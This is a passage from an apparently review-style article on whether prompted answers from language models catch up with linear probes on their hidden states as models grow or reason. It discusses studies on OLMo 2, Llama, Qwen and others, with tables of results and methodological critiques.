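Probes tend to extract more information from larger models, so prompted answers have to improve faster than the probes to catch up. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark showed that a linear probe on Llama 2 could estimate where a landmark is and when a historical figure died. According to the literature review in *Revealing economic facts*, Godey and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models represent such places and dates more accurately.

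Probes can improve only slightly as models grow. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on three models and tested them on six datasets. The average AUROC was 0.887 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.913 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.916 for Llama 3.3 70B. The largest model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smallest, but its probe's average AUROC was less than 0.03 higher.

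Whether a probe improves with model size can also depend on which token it reads. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models of 0.6B to 14B parameters on spelling, with prompts such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". They read the hidden states at the word's own tokens, in a sentence that mentioned the word but asked nothing about it, and at the last token of the question, where the model is about to answer. They compared the probe's score in each place with a baseline that could use only simple features of the word, such as its length and set of letters.

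The probe's score at the word's own tokens did not grow reliably with model size, and about 70% of what it found there was already in the embedding layer. The score at the last token of the question rose clearly with size, and all of the rise came from the later layers. In Qwen3 0.6B, a probe for the last letter scored 30.7 points above the baseline at the word and 25.7 points above it at the end of the question. In the 14B model Phi-4, the probe scored higher at the end of the question (43.4 points above the baseline) than at the word (34.4).

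Acharya and colleagues could not tell whether larger models compute more at the end of the question or only put the information into a form that a linear probe can read. Either way, the choice of token affects how the gap changes with model size, because the probe accuracy that prompting has to match rises with size at the end of the question but stays nearly constant at the word itself.

### Known facts and usable facts

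An older study, *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models* (Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues, 2023), measured a related gap in OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at sizes from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It first counted how many facts each model could complete, such as the university that Barack Obama graduated from, out of 34,000 collected by Petroni and colleagues. To get the most out of each model, it used soft prompts, which are trained vectors that replace written instructions.

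Kazemnejad and colleagues then built a second task from the facts the model had completed correctly. The model had to pick the sentence that stated a fact ("Barack Obama graduated from Harvard") out of a large set of false or irrelevant ones. They trained the model to do this on 60% of its known facts and tested it on the other 40%, so a failure could not mean that the model had never learned the fact.

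Larger models completed more facts, but the share of those facts that they could use in the second task did not increase. OPT 125M completed 34% of the facts, but no model smaller than 13B could use that many in the second task.

This gap differs from the one between probing and prompting, because the count of known facts measures the model's output under an unusually good prompt, and the second score comes from a model whose parameters have changed in training. But the study shows that models of up to 13B parameters may produce a fact in one setting and fail to use it in another. A high score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that prompting in general has caught up with probing.

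### OLMo 2 on facts from its training text

Ye and colleagues tested the 7B, 13B and 32B instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. Another model wrote the questions from passages in OLMo 2's training text. The table shows the results for facts from web pages.

| Facts from the web | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no worked examples | 83.3 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
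| Prompted answer, no worked examples | 70.1 | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| Difference | 13.2 | 8.2 | −1.9 |
| Linear probe, five worked examples | 81.5 | 83.6 | 85.3 |
| Prompted answer, five worked examples | 76.0 | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| Difference | 5.5 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, prompting seems to overtake the probe as models grow. The prompted score rises by 10 points and the probe's score falls by 5, so a third of the change comes from the probe's decline. With five examples in the prompt, the probe's score rises with model size, and the difference between the two scores is the same at 32B as at 7B.

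The probe's score is also unsuitable for calculating the gap, because it is the average probability the probe gives to right answers, not its accuracy. A probe that gave every answer a probability of 90%, right or wrong, would score 90. The fall to 78.3 therefore does not show that the probe got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the crossing at 32B does not show that prompting overtook it.

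Ye and colleagues warn that their metrics are not directly comparable, and they use ranks to support their claim that the gap narrows. They ranked 48 combinations of model, question set and prompt by each metric. In the 7B model, web facts without worked examples ranked 5th by probe score and 23rd by accuracy; in the 32B model, they ranked 15th and 5th. Ranking removes the difference in units, but the puzzling fall in the probe's score remains.

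A second classifier in the same study allows a fairer comparison. It uses SAPLMA, a method that estimates from hidden states whether a statement is true, to choose among the same four options as the model. Its input was each question and option without instructions, so it has one score per model whatever the prompt. The gaps below are that score minus the prompted accuracy, for web facts and for questions about things the training text mentions only once.

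| Score or gap | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web facts: SAPLMA accuracy | 83.2% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Gap with no worked examples | 13.2 points | 10.1 points | 6.0 points |
| Gap with five worked examples | 7.2 points | 9.3 points | 6.3 points |
| Facts seen once: SAPLMA accuracy | 75.7% | 77.5% | 79.4% |
| Gap with no worked examples | 22.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap with five worked examples | 12.4 points | 13.1 points | 11.7 points |

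This classifier improves with size, but prompting without worked examples improves faster, so the gap roughly halves for both kinds of fact. The gap also narrows in log odds, from 0.75 to 0.43 for web facts and from 0.99 to 0.58 for facts seen once, so a ceiling on the scores does not explain the narrowing.

With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap hardly changes between 7B and 32B, whether measured in percentage points or log odds. It stays at about 6 points on web facts and 12 points on facts seen once. The examples raised the 7B model's accuracy by 6 points on web facts and 10 points on facts seen once, but slightly lowered the 32B model's. Much of the 7B model's extra gap therefore came from prompting it without examples, which fits the earlier suggestion that larger models need less help to understand a prompt.

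The study's scoring of prompted answers also disadvantages the small models. Ye and colleagues averaged accuracy over 11 answers to each question, ten of them sampled according to the model's probabilities. A model that gives the right option a probability of 60% therefore scores about 60% on that question, even though its preferred answer is right. SAPLMA is always scored on its top choice. On facts seen once, without worked examples, the most frequent option made up 74% of the 7B model's answers and 82% of the 32B model's, so sampling probably lowered the 7B model's score more. If only the preferred answers were scored, the gap without worked examples might be smaller at 7B and shrink less steeply as models grow.

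The gap was small for facts from academic papers, where SAPLMA and the prompted answers were within 4 points of each other at every model size, with and without worked examples.

Ye and colleagues also wrote questions about events that took place after the release of OLMo 2. The models cannot have stored these events, though some of the questions may be answerable from older knowledge. SAPLMA still beat the prompted answers, by 20 points at 7B, 22 at 13B and 14 at 32B. It may have used the plausibility of each option, or learned from its labels what a correct option tends to look like. The same cues could contribute to its lead on facts from the training text, so this lead may overstate how much the models know but fail to express.

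### Judging their own answers

Ye and colleagues also showed each model its own answers and asked whether they were correct. This self-check is also a prompted measure, similar to the "True" score in Gekhman and colleagues' study. On academic facts from the training text, its accuracy rose from 28% at 7B to 84% at 32B, which looks like a new ability. The table compares these accuracies with those of two strategies that require no judgement.

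| Academic facts, no worked examples | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's self-check | 28.0% | 62.5% | 83.8% |
| Always replying "correct" | 75.5% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| Always replying "incorrect" | 24.5% | 20.2% | 17.0% |

The 7B model's score is close to what it would get by rejecting every answer, and the 32B model's is close to what it would get by accepting every answer. Most of the rise in score between the two models could therefore come from a shift in the threshold for accepting an answer rather than from better judgement. Ye and colleagues describe the 7B model as overconfident, but its scores are consistent with almost always replying "incorrect". They acknowledge that they did not account for the balance between right and wrong answers.

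On questions about events after the models' release, the 32B model's self-check scored 53% to 55%, close to chance (50%). Ye and colleagues conclude that self-checking collapses on facts outside the training text. But they had first removed every question that any of the three models had ever answered correctly without being given answer options. Without this filter, the 32B model scored 66.9% on one set and 64.3% on the other, while a model that ignored the content and replied "correct" at a fixed rate could score at most 58.2% and 60.5%. The clearest evidence that the 32B model can check its own answers therefore comes from events it never saw in training, where wrong answers are common enough for a good check to score noticeably above that baseline.

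### Economic statistics from 1B to 70B

*Revealing economic facts* covers the widest range of sizes, with Llama models of 1B, 8B and 70B parameters and a 3.8B model from Microsoft. The models completed sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" for 3,142 US counties and gave financial figures for 1,986 US companies. A linear probe estimated the same numbers from the hidden states. The study scored the models' answers and the probe's estimates by rank correlation, which is 1 when they put the counties or companies in the right order.

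The probe improved consistently with model size, while the written answers did so less consistently. The gap in correlation between them was larger in the small models, but it still averaged 0.16 at 8B and 70B. So prompting partly caught up among the smallest models, but the almost ninefold increase in size from 8B to 70B did not close the remaining gap.

The 70B result may understate the gap. The study took the written answers from the full model but the hidden states from a copy compressed to only a few bits per weight. Compression discards detail, so it more likely lowered the probe's score than raised it. The study also dropped impossible written answers, such as unemployment rates above 50%, and scored both methods on what remained. If small models gave more of these answers, dropping them made the small models' gaps look smaller, and the gap could narrow more steeply from 1B to 8B than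 the results show.

Rank correlation is unaffected by a constant error in the estimates, so a shifted threshold cannot explain this gap. For most statistics, the 8B model's written answers repeated the same few values, even for counties in the same state, while the probe's estimates varied from county to county. A model that writes the same unemployment rate for dozens of counties cannot rank them, whatever its hidden states contain. For widely published statistics such as population, the model often recalled the exact number, and its written answers were at least as good as the probe's.

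The probe needed only a few dozen labels, and the study also found a way to estimate a statistic without true labels for it. It trained a small neural network on the true values of other statistics and on the model's own written answers, which served as noisy labels. The network's estimates beat the written answers by 7.2 points on average, so true labels for the target statistic cannot account for all of the probe's advantage at 8B. When trained only on other statistics, the network did worse than the written answers, so it needed some indication of what the target was.

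The pattern is similar for knowledge of myths. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) compared the smallest and largest models in five families and found that the gap shrank in every family but never closed. In Llama models from 1.2B to 8B parameters, the probe's score rose from 0.79 to 0.88 and the written answers' score rose from 0.09 to 0.25, which narrowed the gap from 0.70 to 0.63. If the trend continued, making a model ten times larger would raise the written answers' score by only about 0.10. A probe that chooses among fixed labels gets some right by chance, so the raw gap probably overstates how much knowledge the models fail to express.

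None of these comparisons goes above 70B parameters. *Revealing economic facts* leaves Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek V3 (671B) to future work. It excludes the leading closed models because, as far as its authors know, no provider gives outsiders access to the models' hidden states.

### A logic task where the gap almost closes

Prompting comes closest to the probe on a task where the model only has to say yes or no. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3 models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and the researchers trained each probe on 29 of them and tested it on the one left out.

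| Measure | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 |
| Score for YES minus score for NO, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.980 |
| Higher-scoring of YES and NO, accuracy | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| Written answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 84.8% |
| YES minus NO with a fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 94.2% |

When prompted, the 0.6B model answered YES to every question, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, while the probe reached 89.8%. Most of that 40-point gap came from a badly placed threshold between YES and NO. Moving the threshold recovered 31 points, which left about 9 points for other causes.

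The ranking itself also came closer to the probe's accuracy. In the 0.6B model, the output ranked the wrong conclusion higher in 11.3% of pairs, and the probe did so in 3.6%. In the 8B model, the figures were 2.0% and 1.1%. The difference also shrinks in log odds, from 1.23 to 0.61, so a ceiling effect doesn't fully explain it. Villuri and colleagues also compared the fixed direction the model uses to choose between YES and NO with the best direction a probe could find. At 0.6B, the fixed direction separated valid from invalid conclusions three quarters as well as the probe's. By 4B, they could not detect a difference in how well the two directions did this. This is the clearest case of a model's readout turning towards the probe's direction as the model grows, as in the earlier illustration, where the angle fell from 60° to 20°.

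Worked examples had much the same effect on the 0.6B model as fitting a threshold. Four examples in the prompt moved the scores from 4.6 standard deviations on the YES side to almost exactly the threshold, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The model's ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same. Something similar may explain why worked examples helped the smallest OLMo 2 model so much and the largest not at all.

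A larger model can do worse when it has to write the answer. The 4B model's written answers were right 93.2% of the time, but the 8B model's were right only 84.8% of the time, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the 8B model had to choose between YES and NO, its accuracy was 94.3%, and those 113 replies account for almost all of the difference. Scoring only the written answers would have shown the gap between probing and prompting widening from 4B to 8B.

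Yan and colleagues found with logic puzzles that the threshold does not always improve with size. In both studies, the larger models' outputs carried more information, but their answers reflected it only where the threshold happened to fall in a useful place.

Villuri and colleagues also found a gap on a task the model could only partly do. The model read a series of moves on a grid and judged whether a stated final position was right. On short paths, the probe's AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's output. On long paths, both were close to chance, at 0.58 and 0.54, so there was little hidden knowledge for a probe to find.

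### Spelling tasks with no common trend

Acharya and colleagues compared probes with prompted answers on several spelling tasks in the same 16 models. They gave the models three worked examples because without them the larger models tended to continue the sentence instead of answering. They then took each model's highest-scoring answer among the allowed letters or digits.

| Task | How the gap changes with size |
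|---|---|
| Last letter of a word | Falls from 42.4 points to 1.3 |
| Number of letters in a word | Narrows, in points and in log odds |
| Letter at a given position | Stays close to zero |
| Letter before a given letter | Grows |
| Two counting tasks | Stays at about 10 to 15 points |

The steepest fall in the gap, on the last-letter task, is a ceiling effect. In the largest models, the probe was already right on 99% to 100% of the last letters, so it had almost no room to improve and any gain in prompting narrowed the gap. When the gap was measured in log odds, its correlation with model size was weak (−0.31) and well within chance. Acharya and colleagues had decided before the analysis to claim a narrowing only if it also appeared in log odds, so they made no such claim for this task.

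The other trends are tentative. After the researchers corrected for the number of trends they tested, only the fall in the gap for the last letter remained significant, and only when the gap was measured in points. The trends also show no obvious pattern across tasks. Finding the letter at a given position and finding the letter before a given letter both require looking something up in the word, yet the gap stayed near zero for one and seemed to grow for the other.

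The models also differed in training and family. The six with instruction tuning or similar further training were slightly smaller on average than the ten base models, but they answered more questions correctly (62% versus 52%). All six came from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, so the study cannot separate the effect of this further training from that of family.

### Training only the readout of a large model

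If a large model's output leaves out information contained in its last hidden state, training a new readout on that state should raise the model's score. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) ran this test in *Releasing the Inner Jev* while building decision models, which give a probability for each listed option. Jev is a commercial decision model.

Their main results come from training Qwen models with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices throughout the network and so changes its hidden states. A 4B model gained 15.7 points on a score that combines accuracy and calibration, and a 27B model gained 7.8. These gains do not measure what a probe could have read from the original models, so they don't show that the gap between probing and prompting is large or that it shrinks with size.

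In separate experiments, Geuter and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained only a new output layer on the last hidden state. This layer is a linear probe that starts from the model's own output rows for A, B, C and so on. They drew its training labels from a pool of 417,825 questions and tested it on seven sets of decisions outside the pool.

For the 4B model, accuracy rose from 76.8% with the original letter rows to 78.5% with the standard training method, a gain of 1.7 points (margin of error 2.0). For the 27B model, the original rows scored 88.3% and none of the trained versions did better. Gemma 4 31B's combined score did not improve either. It was 79.6 with the original rows, after a correction for overconfidence, and 78.9 with a trained output layer. A shortage of labels is very unlikely to be the reason. In the two larger models, the letter choices already captured nearly everything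 that a general-purpose linear readout could find in the last hidden state.

This agrees with Garcia's result for multiple-choice exams, where retraining the letter rows made Qwen3-8B worse. The finding is narrow, though, because this output layer had to work for tasks it had never seen, while most probes are trained on the task they are tested on. A probe trained on one of the seven sets could learn that set's own standard for a right answer. The test also covers only the last layer and the last token of the prompt. SAPLMA, which was applied to each option separately at the best layer found, still beat OLMo 2 32B by 6 to 12 points on web facts and facts seen once. Where a gap remains in a model of about 30B parameters, it is therefore more likely to come from earlier layers, the way the options are presented or task-specific labels than from a poor match between the last hidden state and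 the letters.

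## Does better reasoning close the gap?

When a problem needs several steps, a model that writes out its reasoning can answer far more accurately than a probe on the prompt. Reasoning helps less, and less reliably, when the model only has to recall a fact. In the two studies that compared reasoned answers with a probe on such facts, the probe mostly remained more accurate.

### Better reasoning at the same size

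Larger models usually reason better, so if the gap narrows with size, better reasoning might be the cause. Researchers can separate the effects of size and reasoning by training models of the same size in different ways. Ye and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 trained to imitate written solutions (supervised tuning) with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

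| GSM8K test problems solved | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning, one attempt | 17.8% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 74.3% | 81.0% | 87.6% |
| Supervised tuning, within eight attempts | 69.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, within eight attempts | 94.3% | 95.4% | 96.5% |

With one attempt per problem, reinforcement learning brought the 7B model to about the level that the 32B model reached with supervised tuning.

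The single-attempt score of 17.8% probably understates what the supervised 7B model could do. The model solved 69% of the problems within eight attempts. It would have stayed at 17.8% if it could solve only a fixed set of problems, and reached 79% if it had a 17.8% chance on every problem. The result is much closer to 79%, so many of the failures had little to do with the particular problem. Some may have occurred because the model did not write its answer in the required form. At 13B and 32B, both kinds of training led to almost the same score within eight attempts, so reinforcement learning mostly made correct solutions more frequent. It brought no consistent gain on programming tasks.

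Ye and colleagues showed that reasoning can improve without a change in model size. They did not report probe scores for these problems, so we can't tell from their results how better reasoning affects the gap.

In 2022, written reasoning seemed to require a very large model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples that included the intermediate steps. In one test problem, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given ordinary examples and 9, the correct answer, when the examples included reasoning. But the method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

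That threshold has since disappeared. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, by Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained for maths solved 72% of the maths problems on a single attempt. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5 4B logic puzzles about five or seven objects. It solved 58% when it answered directly and 85% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

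### What written reasoning adds

A probe on the last token of a prompt reads the result of a single pass through the layers. Each token of written reasoning adds another pass, which gives the model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. A prompt can therefore contain everything needed to solve a problem even though its last hidden state holds no solution that a probe could read.

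Han and colleagues found that written reasoning far outperformed probing on puzzles in which a short chain of rules picks out one of several candidates. A probe on the prompt's hidden state chose the right candidate 17.8% of the time, no better than guessing (18.0%). After writing out its reasoning, Qwen3.5 4B was right on 98.7% of the puzzles, a gap of −80.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B scored at chance when it answered directly and reached 51.1% with reasoning. Larger probes memorised more of the training puzzles but did no better on new ones. Han and colleagues caution that a failed probe does not prove that the model needed to write out its reasoning.

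A negative gap of this kind arises because the model computed something new after the point where the probe was applied. It does not mean that prompting is better at extracting what the prompt's hidden states contain.

Reasoning can also open a new gap, because the hidden states it produces may support a better answer than the one the model gives. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tested this on GSM8K by copying the hidden state of a single token from a written solution into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A copied state counted as useful if it made the answer correct. Failed solutions also contained useful states, although these were more widely spread through correct solutions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used a similar test to label hidden states, and trained probes to distinguish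 them. A probe trained on one task also worked on others, especially those that needed the same type of reasoning.

The copying test is an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge because a chain may run to hundreds of tokens, and trying each one gives the model many chances to hit the right answer by luck. The researcher also needs to know the right answer to recognise which states were useful, unless a probe can pick them out.

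### Recalling a single fact

A question that asks for one stored fact may not require any reasoning. Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning led to very small gains or losses on one-step maths problems, and the results for OLMo 2 on facts from its training text are similar. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for direct answers and the second is for answers after step-by-step reasoning, both without worked examples.

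| OLMo 2, direct → with reasoning | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic facts, accuracy | 75.5% → 71.3% | 79.8% → 79.8% | 83.0% → 82.4% |
| Web facts, accuracy | 70.1% → 66.3% | 74.3% → 75.6% | 80.2% → 78.9% |
| Facts seen once, accuracy | 53.6% → 50.3% | 60.9% → 62.6% | 68.2% → 66.0% |
| SAPLMA's lead on web facts, points | 13.2 → 16.9 | 10.1 → 8.8 | 6.0 → 7.3 |

Reasoning lowered the 7B model's score by three to four points on each kind of fact and made little difference to the larger models. SAPLMA's score is the same whatever the prompt, so reasoning changes its lead only by changing the model's answers. With reasoning, the gap on web facts narrows from 16.9 points at 7B to 7.3 at 32B. It narrows more than it does without reasoning, but only because reasoning lowered the 7B model's score.

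Reasoning also distorts the direct probability reading. On one set of questions about events after the models' release, it raised the 7B model's average probability for the text of the right answer from 28% to 53%, while accuracy fell from 33.9% to 31.7%. This is likely because the reasoning repeats the wording of the options, which makes the text of any of them more probable afterwards.

*Revealing economic facts* tested a dedicated reasoning model, which OLMo 2 is not. It compared QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained to reason at length, with Qwen2.5 32B, the model it was built from. The reasoning model wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model. The extra text helped substantially on the three county statistics where the ordinary model did worst, but it did not consistently improve answers across all the statistics. A linear probe on the ordinary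 model's prompt beat both models' written answers on most of the statistics.

One of QwQ's answers suggests why. Asked what share of mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, was overdue in 2019, the model considered hurricane damage and the local economy, but it put the national rate at 3–4% at one point in its answer and at about 1.8% at another. Sensible local adjustments do not produce a good estimate if the starting figure is doubtful, and a starting figure that changes from one county to the next would distort the ranking of counties. The probe, by contrast, could learn the scale from labelled examples from other counties. The study did not probe QwQ, so it is unclear whether training for reasoning changed what the hidden states contain.

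### When reasoning does help recall

Two studies from 2026 found larger benefits in models trained to reason. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so they could compare the two settings with the same parameters. They asked simple factual questions, including the same four kinds of fact as the Volvo question. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

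To find out why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. With its real reasoning, the model averaged 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler alone produced most of the single-attempt gain. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the extra computation is a cause. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tried a row of dots in place of reasoning and found no benefit, but their models were not trained to reason before answering.

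Filler never fully matched real reasoning, because the content of the reasoning also matters. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name when it answered directly and the right one after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again named the right king, but it did not when given filler of the same length instead.

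The recalled facts can also be wrong. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

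In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original Wikipedia passage, for example by completing a sentence about the club where Oasis played their first gig. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

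That difference is good evidence that reasoning helps with retrieval and not only with guessing. The recovery rate is somewhat too high, though, because the classification counts facts that a model gains by reasoning but not those it loses. Facts near the pass mark can also switch between passing and failing by chance from one set of answers to the next.

In Gemma 3, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1B to 23% at 27B. As it fell, a growing share of the errors came from facts the model had stored but could not recall. Such facts reached 40% of the total without reasoning and 33% with it. Larger models gained knowledge faster than they gained the ability to recall it, and step-by-step reasoning closed only a little of that gap.

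Neither study used a hidden-state probe. Gekhman's 2025 study of hidden knowledge found right answers that a probe ranked first but the model never gave in 1,000 attempts. Reasoning may bring out some of those answers, but nobody in these studies checked. In their reasoning study, Gekhman and colleagues also report that weaker models gain more, which would narrow the differences between models. However, they measure relative gains, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts for five times as much as one from 50% to 60%. They also tested only three models.

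Models do not seem to use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction did not help on maths, where models reason well by default. Reinforcement learning on factual questions improved recall further.

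More reasoning is not always better. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) concludes that giving reasoning models more computation is not yet effective for factual questions, though switching reasoning on could still help. In Gekhman and colleagues' filler experiment, the benefit on one set of questions grew until about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

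### Probes during the reasoning

If a model settles on its answer early, the rest of its reasoning adds little. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from a model's reasoning so far, which of four options it would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct. Linear probes on a single token did barely better than chance, but probes that learned which tokens to weigh most heavily worked well.

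On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, these probes could predict the final choice of DeepSeek-R1, a 671B model, almost from the start. Another language model, given only the text of the reasoning, could not identify the choice until much later. On the very hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, both methods began near chance and improved together, as did a third method, which cut the reasoning short and made DeepSeek-R1 answer. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

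Reasoning helped with the open questions in *Thinking to Recall*, but most of the reasoning on MMLU was unnecessary. This may be because MMLU provides answer options. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble with reverse questions than direct ones when they had to supply the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list.

Boppana and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models from 1.5B to 32B. In the smallest, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. At the start of the reasoning, the probe predicted the final choice better in larger models, although the 7B, 14B and 32B models differed little. The gap between the probe and making the model answer early also narrowed as size increased. This fits the general pattern of prompting catching up, but the smaller models are versions of Qwen2.5 and have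 a different architecture from the 671B DeepSeek-R1.

A probe in the middle of a chain can wrongly suggest that the model has decided. In the rule puzzles, Han and colleagues placed probes just before the reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. A probe for the model's answer was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in the conclusion, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before. Much of what looks like early knowledge of an answer may therefore be preparation to write the next word.

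When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a different kind of probe, the order reversed, and the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate. This agrees with Boppana and colleagues' finding that models commit early to an answer on recall questions. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a decision that a model reached by reasoning. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was still 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as for a classifier that used only the text. It was 0.976 at the end, but by then the hidden states could have been encoding the decision from the written explanation.

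Probes can also check the reasoning itself. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on Qwen3-8B's hidden states to flag wrong steps in its solutions. They compared it with the model's own judgement, measured by a prompted "True" score, and with reward models, which are separate language models trained to grade the text of each step. The scores below measure how well each method finds wrong steps without raising false alarms, and higher is better.

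| Method | Maths | Planning and general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Prompted "True" score | 0.132 | 0.404 |
| Best reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.498 | 0.667 |

The model could write out maths solutions, but asking it which steps were wrong was almost useless. Training accounts for much of the probe's lead, since the best reward model did slightly better than the probe in maths from the text alone. The probe did better on planning and general questions, which it was not trained on. Qwen3-8B supplied the probe's labels by grading its own steps with the correct final answer in view.

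### Predicting success before the reasoning starts

A probe on the prompt should predict less when the model works out more after the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest levels, its accuracy on maths problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe that predicted its success fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

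Most of this fall probably happened because the model's remaining failures were harder to predict from anything in the prompt, and had little to do with the hidden states. The score of a classifier that used only the question's words also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58. On a separate set of competition problems, the linear probe's correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 and the word-based classifier's fell from 0.42 to 0.25, so the probe's lead hardly changed.

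There is only weak evidence that the signal is still present but becomes non-linear at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest this because a non-linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, but on the competition problems the same kind of probe dropped from 0.44 to 0.11, well below the linear probe.

### When long answers hide ability

Large models can also score lower because they write too much, which would make the gap look wider at large sizes. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which models of up to 10B parameters beat those above 70B. Hakim then asked three small and four large models for short answers to these problems. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, asking for short answers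 did not reduce the small models' lead.

The size of the gain is hard to interpret because Hakim chose the problems on which large models had done badly. Almost any change of prompt would tend to raise their scores towards their usual level and lower the small models' scores. The large models overtook the small ones in maths and science, but on only 13 and 11 problems. A fairer test would use a short-answer prompt on all 1,485 problems and include another prompt that changes the wording without changing the answer length.

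## What do studies of emergent abilities show about the gap?

When a large model passes a test that smaller models fail, it may have learned something new, or it may have learned to express something that a probe could already have read in the smaller models. Prompted scores look the same in both cases.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, counts 137 abilities on the 2022 paper's list.

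The sizes listed for these abilities can change. In 2022, the prompted "True" score, one of the entries on the list, beat the usual measures of confidence only in a 52B model. But in 2025, it was the best output-based method in the 7B to 9B models that Gekhman and colleagues tested.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right:

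exact match = p^L

For a five-token answer, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 0.70 to 0.95 raises exact match from 17% to 77%. The average number of wrong tokens changes more gradually, falling from 1.5 to 0.25. A model family whose p rises smoothly with size can therefore seem to gain an ability suddenly when it is scored by exact match.

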